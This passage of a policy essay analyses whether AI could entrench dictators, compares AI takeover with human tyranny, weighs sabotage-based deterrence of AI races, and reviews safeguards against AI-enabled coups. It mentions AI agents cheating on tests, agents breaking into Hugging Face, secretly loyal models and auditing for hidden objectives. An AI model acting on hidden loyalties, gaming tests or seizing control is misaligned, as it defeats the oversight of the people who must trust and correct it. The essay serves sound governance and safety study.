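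Rulers may also quarrel among themselves, and losing can be disastrous. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of personalist dictators, who rule without a party or army strong enough to restrain them, ended up in exile, in prison or dead after losing power, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Members of a small ruling group therefore have good reason to strike before a colleague does. If they share control of the AI, each has a motive to take sole control. Even a group whose members were all like Stalin might not be stable, since each would remember what Stalin did to his colleagues. Rulers could ask an AI to enforce a bargain between them, but they would have to trust whoever built it.

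Foreign rivals may be the hardest problem for anyone who wants to rule forever. As the earlier calculation showed, a 0.5 percent yearly risk of defeat makes a thousand-year reign very unlikely. In Caplan's conditional estimates, the survival of other countries is also almost decisive. In December 2026 the leading American and Chinese models are only months apart, and no state is close to dominating the rest. But a dictatorship in a large nuclear-armed country might have little to fear from invasion, so rivals protect better against a permanent world dictatorship than against a very long national one.

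The arguments for permanence also assume far more capable AI than anyone has. *AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill's essay both assume AGI, and MacAskill also assumes that it will set off explosive technological development. An AI that enforces a constitution would have to keep making sound judgements for centuries. OpenAI's agents still need help with most research tasks that would take a person a few hours, and some have cheated on their tests. Existing AI still needs engineers, and it can't keep a ruler alive. But it can probably lower the yearly risk of collapse for a government that already has a police force, as facial recognition seems to have done in China on a small scale.

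Near-AGI could therefore help a dictatorship last for decades, but there is no good reason to think it could make one permanent. The stronger version of the premise is that near-AGI could keep a dictator in power until better AI arrives, but everybody else is waiting for better AI too. He may be able to entrench himself if his country gets it first, but if his country gets it third, he may have survived only long enough for somebody else to dominate him.

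### Would a human dictator be better or worse than an AI?

A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe by Toby Ord's definition. Giving a few trusted people tight control over AI might be worth the danger if a human dictatorship would be much less bad than an AI takeover, but not if the two are equally bad, since it would then only replace one catastrophe with another.

People who fear an AI takeover more than a human dictatorship point out that even a cruel dictator is human. He probably has friends and family, enjoys some of the same things as other people, and would rather have living subjects than none. With the wealth that advanced AI could produce, he could give everybody a comfortable life at almost no cost to himself. MacAskill accepts that he might also mellow, reflect on what he has done or give up power. An AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would by definition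 have goals they did not intend, and those goals might not include people.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that people who seek dictatorial power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so they are more likely than an average person to do something like torture their enemies for entertainment, whereas an AI with strange goals might have no interest in anyone's suffering. A dictator would also be free of the arguments and social pressure that have often led people to change their moral views, and he could surround himself with human or artificial flatterers. With only one set of values in charge, there would be no bargains between people who care about different things.

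MacAskill also questions the assumption that an AI takeover leaves nothing behind, since the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own even if it killed everyone. Anyone who says this would be worse than a human dictatorship therefore has to judge what the AI's civilisation would be like. He suspects that most of his readers would still prefer a human one.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Give a good future a value of 1 and a future after an AI takeover a value of 0. Suppose that a share s of dictators would create a future as bad as the good one is good, with a value of −1, and that the rest would preserve a fraction v of the good future's value. The average value of a human takeover is then:

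v × (1 − s) − s

If an ordinary dictator preserved nine-tenths of the value, a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover unless more than 47 percent of dictators would be monstrous. If he preserved only a fifth, because he wasted the rest on himself or never allowed anyone to improve on his ideas, that threshold would fall to 17 percent. It could be lower still if the AI's civilisation had some value.

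No evidence settles these numbers. There have been many monstrous dictators, but none with unlimited wealth and no enemies left to fear, and there are no AI civilisations to study. The comparison is somewhat easier for people alive today, because an AI takeover seems more likely to kill them all, whereas a dictator would probably let most of them live. It is much less clear which would be worse over the very long run, so it would be unwise to accept a large increase in one danger for a small reduction in the other.

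## The comparison with mutually assured destruction

A country that gained a long lead in AI could threaten its rivals as well as its own citizens, and rivals who expected this might try to stop it. The argument's sixth premise compares this shared fear to mutually assured destruction. But fear restrained the two sides in the Cold War only because of particular facts about nuclear weapons, few of which clearly hold for AI.

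### What made nuclear deterrence work

If one of two nuclear-armed countries attacked and destroyed most of the other's missiles, a few surviving submarines could still destroy the attacker's cities. Nothing the attacker could gain would be worth that, so neither country attacks. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability, and nuclear powers protect theirs by hiding submarines at sea and moving launchers around on land.

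Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe several other conditions. Each side knows what will provoke retaliation, because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. Each can see missiles coming and tell who fired them. Retaliation will almost certainly get through, and it would do the attacker more damage than any government could bear. The weapons launch only when people decide to launch them. Each side also knows the other understands all this.

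The superpowers had to work to preserve these conditions. A country with a perfect missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, so in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences and kept both vulnerable. But MAD has never been completely safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. Even if AI closely resembled MAD, that would therefore be only moderately reassuring.

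### Three claims within the comparison

People who compare AI with mutually assured destruction can mean that one country's dominance in AI would threaten every rival's survival, that fear of one another could restrain all the rivals, or that a race could ruin everyone, including the winner. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Whether one country's dominance in AI threatens another's survival depends on what superior AI could do to a nuclear-armed state. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of danger. Some weapons, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a whole country's infrastructure, would let their owner overpower rivals in everything short of nuclear war. Others would cancel out nuclear deterrence. For example, AI might find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped any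 missiles the enemy had left. The country that owned such AI could dictate to all others, and its AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get so far ahead. Progress may be gradual, rivals can steal models, and states can probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back after an attack. The leading American and Chinese models have stayed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI does AI research by itself. That is a reasonable fear about superintelligence, but near-AGI has not given any country the power to disarm another.

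The idea that everyone could lose comes mainly from the danger of misalignment. Countries in a race have less time to make their AI safe, and a superintelligence that escaped control could destroy its makers along with everyone else. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more rather than let a rival win. If several projects each take an independent risk r:

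chance that at least one escapes control = 1 − (1 − r)^(number of projects)

At 10 percent each, two projects create a 19 percent risk and five create a 41 percent risk.

The danger of losing control of a superintelligence is less likely to restrain anyone than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attacker fears enemy missiles that both sides know exist, whereas the leaders of a country racing towards superintelligence may not believe their own system is dangerous. In his post on arguments against AI safety, Bengio writes that if people lose control of such a system, it won't matter which political system they prefer, because "We all lose." But he also worries that governments will see a rival's supremacy as the more concrete danger, since it is familiar from centuries of war, while loss of control seems speculative.

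Fear of shared ruin might therefore not prevent a race from ending in it. Mutual fear can restrain everybody, as it did under MAD, only if somebody can make a threat that the others believe.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter governments from trying to build a superintelligence. They argue that no great power would wait while a rival built one, because the rival could dominate everybody else if it kept control of the system and would put everybody in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

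The clearest trigger is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

A state could begin with mild measures and move on to harsher ones if those failed:

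| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read an AI company's internal messages and spy on its staff |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the model turns out worse |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider conflict | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

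Training runs often disappoint for innocent reasons, which makes covert sabotage easy to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

They think this stand-off already exists, but that states have to keep it stable. Each state should make clear what it would sabotage and how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Countries should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. They should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats might not deter them.

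Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the project obeyed the rules, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets. They hope the stand-off would give states a reason to accept inspections and time to reach agreements that each could check, but they do not expect it to last for decades.

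Under MAD, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM therefore shouldn't be judged by the requirements of retaliation. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, as long as it expected somebody to.

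This is a good answer to critics who say that MAIM lacks a second strike or that nobody could identify the attacker. But it means more depends on whether a state can tell which projects are dangerous, notice them in time, and stop them without starting a war.

### Objections to the threat of sabotage

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies may watch chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to see, and miss improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Research spread across many laboratories is also hard to follow. Spying also causes tension, because a state that spies on a rival to check its progress can use the same access to steal its secrets.

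Arnold worries that a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. An invented example shows how common the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any year that a rival is close to dominance. Intelligence agencies would notice this 90 percent of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when nothing is happening. The chance that an alarm is real is:

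(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

A government that acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project more than five times as often as a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on one another and panic even without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce mistakes. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that the plan for getting inspections is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something easier to identify, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but the rival would see that as blackmail.

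Abecassis also doubts that fully automated AI research would make a good red line. A country that reached that point might need very little time to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all its rivals combined. It could also approach the line in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. To some extent this is already happening, since AI leads more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. That is well short of full automation, but it is unclear whether a rival should object when the share reaches half or wait until it reaches nine-tenths.

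Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a country can stay well clear of that line by not attacking power grids, whereas staying as far from a vague line on AI research would mean giving up research it wants for ordinary reasons.

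The most serious objection may be that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably be more dangerous still. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American dominance. If the Americans knew this, they would have little reason to believe China's threat of sabotage.

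Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself an aggressive act, so sabotage could be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this once they understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Escalating in small steps would also let a state show its concern before doing anything drastic. Open cyberattacks might work this way, but covert sabotage is a poor warning because it succeeds best when the victim thinks its training run simply went badly.

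A country could also try to protect its AI from attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest it might bury its data centres, spread training across many sites or rebuild whatever a rival destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build, that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and that it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that anyone who fortified a project would fall behind in the race and reveal hostile intentions. They also say that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, and the break-in at OpenAI in September 2026 supports this. These objections are convincing while the best AI needs enormous data centres, but less so if researchers learn to train it on scattered or much smaller ones.

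Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can restore a version of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis's essay for MIRI. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other and continue at a slower pace, but he has not yet seen sabotage stop AI development altogether.

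Delay may not be enough to deter a country that hopes to win everything. If sabotage costs it only the project, the race is worth entering when:

chance that sabotage fails × prize > cost of the project

If the prize is worth 1,000, the project costs 50 and sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the expected prize is 100, which is more than the project's cost, so the country should race. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. Otherwise, its rivals would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, such as its wider economy. Abecassis warns that such threats are less stable and more likely to lead to war.

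Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would help even if a country kept racing, because the threat of sabotage would push it towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is plausible, but sabotage would then be a way to slow the race, whereas MAD gave each side an overwhelming reason not to attack at all.

### A model of striking first

David Tan, a finance researcher, uses game theory to explain why fear might fail to stop an AI race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts that race with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country decides whether to attack first. The attack has a probability π of disarming the enemy, in which case the attacker wins a prize worth V. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses D. The attack costs I either way. If the country waits, peace continues, and the model counts that as zero.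 Attacking is better than waiting if:

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

The prize therefore has to be larger than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Suppose an attacker would lose 5 by attacking and another 100 if the enemy retaliated. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must exceed 950 for the attack to be worthwhile. If the chance is 90 percent, a prize of about 17 is enough. A secure second strike deters attack by keeping that chance low. More destructive retaliation also deters attack. Doubling the loss from retaliation to 200 raises the threshold at a 10 percent chance from 950 to 1,850.

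In Tan's model of the race to AGI, the same symbols mean different things. There π is the probability that the first AGI is aligned with its owner, D is the cost to each country if it is not, and I is the cost of deploying it. If the AGI is aligned, the country that deployed it gets everything and its rival gets nothing. The average results are:

country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

country that waits while its rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

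The country that waits suffers the catastrophe just as badly, so the same loss appears in both lines. When Tan compares them it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever:

V > I ÷ π

However terrible the catastrophe would be, it makes no difference to this choice. With the same numbers as before, the two thresholds are:

| π | A nuclear attack pays if the prize exceeds | Deploying AGI first beats waiting if the prize exceeds |
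|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 50 |
| 50% | 110 | 10 |
| 90% | 17 | 6 |

The nuclear column also gives the prize at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile in itself, after the country counts its own losses from a catastrophe. With a prize of 500 and a 10 percent chance of alignment, a country expects to lose 45 if it deploys and 90 if its rival deploys instead. Each would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each has a reason to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

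Sharing the benefits would reduce the incentive to go first. If the loser receives a share S, going first is better than following only when the prize exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). At a 10 percent chance of alignment, promising the loser a quarter of the benefits would raise this threshold from 50 to 100. With equal shares, no prize would be large enough. Tan therefore suggests a treaty to share the benefits, though a country that had just become all-powerful might not keep its word.

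The contrast with nuclear war depends heavily on what Tan assumes will happen to a country that holds back. In the nuclear model it gets peace, while in the AGI model its rival deploys. Tan defends this assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way. He cites a study from the research organisation RAND, which found that countries deciding whether to race at all could stably cooperate if they feared misalignment more than they valued winning.

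A small change to the model covers both situations. If r is the probability that the rival deploys when this country waits, the threshold is:

V* = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

At a 10 percent chance of alignment, the threshold is 50 if the rival is certain to deploy, 140 if the chance that it will is 90 percent, and 500 if the chance is 50 percent. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a country that believes its rival might hold back too. Inspections would be useful even without sabotage, because they could show each side that the other has not secretly deployed.

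### Whether the loser could retaliate

Tan also assumes that the losing country would have no second strike, because AGI would make its owner dominant in every field. But China, Russia and the United States all have large nuclear arsenals, and would still have them after an AI laboratory built AGI.

His own equations show why this matters. He considers a penalty that only the country deploying unsafe AGI would have to pay. Because its rival does not pay it, the penalty does not cancel out, and it raises the threshold for going first. Nuclear retaliation would have a similar effect, although it might come even if the AGI worked perfectly. If the country that deploys first faces a probability q of retaliation that costs it R:

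V* = (I + qR) ÷ π

Suppose R is 100 and the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Without retaliation, the prize must exceed only 6. A 10 percent chance of retaliation raises that threshold to 17, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 61.

The probability q depends partly on whether the loser's weapons would survive. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others fear that a superintelligence could find submarines or build an airtight missile defence. Nobody can settle this in advance, but the winner would probably need new sensors, interceptors and ships as well as better plans. Building this equipment would give the loser some time to respond.

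It also depends on whether the loser would use the weapons. The winner has nuclear weapons too, so retaliation would be close to suicide. A government might credibly threaten it to prevent an invasion or forced disarmament. It could hardly make the same threat to stop a rival's AI from taking over its export markets or running clever propaganda in its elections. Nuclear arsenals would therefore protect their owners fairly well against conquest, but much less against other kinds of domination. Tan's assumption seems too strong for the great powers, but may be realistic for a country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

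### Preventive war

If states expect their nuclear forces to stop protecting them, they have a reason to attack while those forces still work. A rival's promise not to exploit its AI would not help much, because nobody could enforce it once the AI had made the rival all-powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. These cases show that people consider preventive war when a rival is about to become much stronger, but governments may not go through with it.

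Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that an AI race would be different. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

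War could also start because governments misjudge how strong each side is. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments could both believe they would win. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already damaged its defences. If both used AI to speed up military decisions, they would have less time to discover the mistake. None of this requires superintelligence, since a government could start a war over near-AGI that was much less capable than it feared.

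Rendall and colleagues warn that American insistence on a race to superintelligence could push China into one. They see little public sign that China is racing, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Instead of threats, they recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both. A rival's loss of control over superintelligence could be just as dangerous, so even competing countries can have a reason to help one another with safety.

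### A ruler and his own citizens

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, so that no country built a superintelligence or conquered the others, each government could still use near-AGI against its own people. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave ordinary AI services alone, but from abroad, a data centre that reads citizens' private messages might look much like one that answers customers' questions. Sabotaging the next model would also not remove the models the police already have. Foreign governments would have much less reason to intervene, because a dictator who spies on his own citizens does not usually threaten another country's survival.

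Bengio warns separately of governments that use AGI to oppress their own people and of nations that use it to dominate others. A stand-off between states addresses only domination from abroad. It could even protect existing dictators, since it would preserve the current balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American government might have to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

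A stand-off could also help a leader take power at home. If foreign agents were trying to sabotage the country's AI, he would have good reasons to keep the work secret, guard the laboratories and watch their staff. He could use the same measures to hide a secret loyalty in the models or to get rid of engineers who objected. Rendall and colleagues write that if the United States reached superintelligence first, as some propose in order to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, its monopoly could empower dictators inside the country.

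Citizens can retaliate by striking, protesting or refusing to serve, soldiers can change sides, and courts can imprison a failed plotter. Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike fits this quite well. Let π be the chance that a ruler can disable all resistance when he cancels an election, and D what he will suffer if he fails. With the same invented numbers, staying in power must be worth more than 950 to him to justify the attempt if his chance is 10 percent, but only more than 17 if it is 90 percent. AI that finds organisers and replaces soldiers raises his chance, just as a weapon that could find every submarine would help a nuclear attacker. A foreign country's missiles have almost no effect on this calculation.

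Rivals inside one country may be in an even less stable position than rival states. If each of two parties expects the other to use AI to entrench itself, each has a reason to act first. The losing party could not threaten nuclear retaliation, and its leaders might already be in prison. This situation is closer to Tan's race for AGI than to MAD. The nearest thing to a second strike would be courts, a legislature and an opposition that had their own capable AI, which the ruler could not switch off.

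## Safeguards against a seizure of power through AI

*AI-enabled coups* recommends several safeguards, including an opposition with its own capable AI, rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways for more people to see what AI companies and governments are doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think these measures could make the risk very low if they are in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power.

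The last column of the table concerns a head of government, who usually has more ways to defeat a safeguard than a general or a company leader has.

| Safeguard | What it should stop | Who would enforce it | How a head of government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules that AI follows the law and serves no party | Democratic backsliding | AI companies, courts | Change the law, or demand a version with other rules |
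| Military AI that refuses unlawful orders | A coup by machines | Suppliers, officers, judges | Declare an emergency and call the orders lawful |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Hidden obedience to a company leader or official | Independent auditors | Choose the auditors, or classify the project |
| AI access for legislators, courts and rival parties | One group having far better AI than everyone else | The legislature | Cut off access on grounds of national security |
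| Several suppliers for the army and the state | One company's hidden loyalty or flaw spreading everywhere | Procurement officials, legislators | Blacklist suppliers that refuse his terms |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Secret preparations | Courts, legislative committees | Prosecute them for leaking secrets |

A safeguard may be useful even if somebody could remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so removing easy chances might prevent most attempts. That is plausible for an executive who discovers that nobody checks what he trains into his models, but less so for a president who will try harder because he expects to go to prison when he leaves office.

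### Rules for the AI itself

AI companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether those seeking power can be held to account, and whether they are acting openly. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed the issue less directly, by ruling out the use of the company's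 models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

A company can adopt or drop such rules quickly. Laws take much longer to pass but are harder to repeal.

It can also be hard for an AI to tell when someone is breaking the rules. If a tax office set out to audit every opposition donor, each request would look legal on its own. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns across many sessions. The reviewers would need to be independent of the leader, who could otherwise order them to report nothing.

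The paper recommends that no single person control enough military machines to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The machines would also refuse to break the law.

It is hard to design military robots that refuse unlawful orders. If President Yoon had sent robots to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, they would have had only minutes to determine whether his orders were lawful. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some emergencies, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him for misusing that power. An army could prohibit its robots in advance from some acts, such as keeping legislators out of the assembly building, even if a president's lawyers call those acts legal. But a rule that rigid might also hold back a president facing a real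 armed revolt.

The earlier example of a plan to cancel an election shows what refusals could achieve. With five people and 15 machines that always obeyed, the plan had a 59 percent chance of success. Suppose all 15 machines run the same model, which has a 90 percent chance of recognising the plan as illegal and refusing:

0.59 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 percent

That is half the plotter's chance when he needed 20 people. But if he gets a copy of the model that someone has edited to remove the refusals, his chance returns to 59 percent. No such edit could change the minds of 20 people at once.

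### Checking for hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty could pass every test of its published rules, so auditors have to look for hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auditors could find an objective hidden by several generations of superhuman AI.

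*AI-enabled coups* also recommends that auditors see the training code and the record of every change to it. To make a loyalty harder to plant, it recommends that separate teams handle different stages of training and that several people review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its weights, in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match, but it would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

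These precautions have to work against the chief executive, who can normally demand access to anything. The paper suggests that a company should avoid making versions of its AI without safeguards, or require several people's permission to use them. It also recommends that a team of testers try to plant a loyalty in the AI themselves, under conditions as realistic as possible. Many of the precautions would slow researchers down, which gives an executive an innocent reason to drop them.

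Buying from several suppliers is supposed to keep one compromised company from controlling a whole army. But if each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, an army with three of them has:

chance that all three are compromised = 0.05^3 = about 1 in 8,000

chance that at least one is = 1 − 0.95^3 = 14 percent

With a single supplier, both figures would be 5 percent. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so dividing the army among three companies could make a coup more likely. The safeguard works much better if each company's AI also monitors the others' systems, as the paper recommends where the stakes are high.

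If these safeguards fail, an insider may still speak up. The paper recommends secure reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and AI systems that alert independent outsiders when a user asks for help with a coup. Internal warnings alone may not be enough. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

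### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The paper counts terms of service among the stronger safeguards, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has shown that a government can take other measures instead.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run lethal weapons without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language, and Anthropic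 refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

One of the department's reasons was that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards and weights. Another was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

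The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her ruling the department may still choose another supplier, but may not punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to stop unrelated business with it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

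On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two of the three judges held that a company could be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The third, Judge Henderson, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

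So a government that dislikes a safeguard in a contract can blacklist the supplier, which may discourage the supplier's competitors from insisting on similar safeguards. In this case, though, the government could not avoid a public dispute, which has gone on for most of a year, and one court has ruled against the government.

The dispute was also about uses that the department considered lawful. A contract for "any lawful use" does not permit a coup, but if the supplier gives up its own restrictions, the department's lawyers will mostly decide what is lawful, and they work for the person giving the orders.

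### Whether a refusing AI puts its maker in charge

Nobody elected Amodei, but if ministries and armies depend on AI that refuses certain orders, the company that trained it decides what an elected government can do, and it can change that decision in the next version. The government can't avoid this by keeping an old version forever. The majority in the September ruling wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A company leader might also pass off his political views as safety rules. If a president lawfully ordered the break-up of a powerful AI company and its systems refused to help, it might be hard to tell whether the refusal was meant to protect the constitution or the company.

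One reply is that a supplier whose AI can only refuse has less power than one that can command an army. But a refusal at a critical moment could still decide a war or a constitutional crisis. Another reply is that the government can buy from another supplier, as Judge Lin said. This requires other suppliers to have good enough models, and it also gives a would-be dictator a way around the refusals.

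It would be better for the legislature to set the limits on national security AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that Congress should do this, rather than the executive alone. An AI that refused to carry out illegal surveillance would then be enforcing a public law that voters could get changed, and outside auditors could check that the company had added no limits of its own.

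The objection is convincing when a company writes broad restrictions by itself, even good ones. It is much weaker against a narrow rule that AI must not help anyone cancel an election or shut down a legislature by force, because no elected government is entitled to do those things. Such a rule still has to apply to the company's own leaders, and outsiders have to be able to verify that it does.

### What governments and companies require

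US and EU rules cover some of the methods someone might use to seize power through AI, but leave the seizure itself mainly to ordinary criminal and constitutional law. The Trump administration's national security memo on AI bans unlawful domestic surveillance and makes agency leaders and military commanders responsible for how their organisations use AI. The memo could restrain a rogue officer, but it does little to restrain the president, because those leaders and commanders answer to him and he can replace the memo.

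The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* says the order on early access to new models is meant to let officials find cybersecurity threats. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. The act defines these risks mainly by deaths and damage, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model might have to persuade a court that it counted as a catastrophic risk.

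The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI and most social scoring, and restricts live facial recognition by police. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the kind most likely to be used in a coup. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must always assess four risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A seizure of power isn't one of the four, though it could count among the other dangers to society that these companies must consider.

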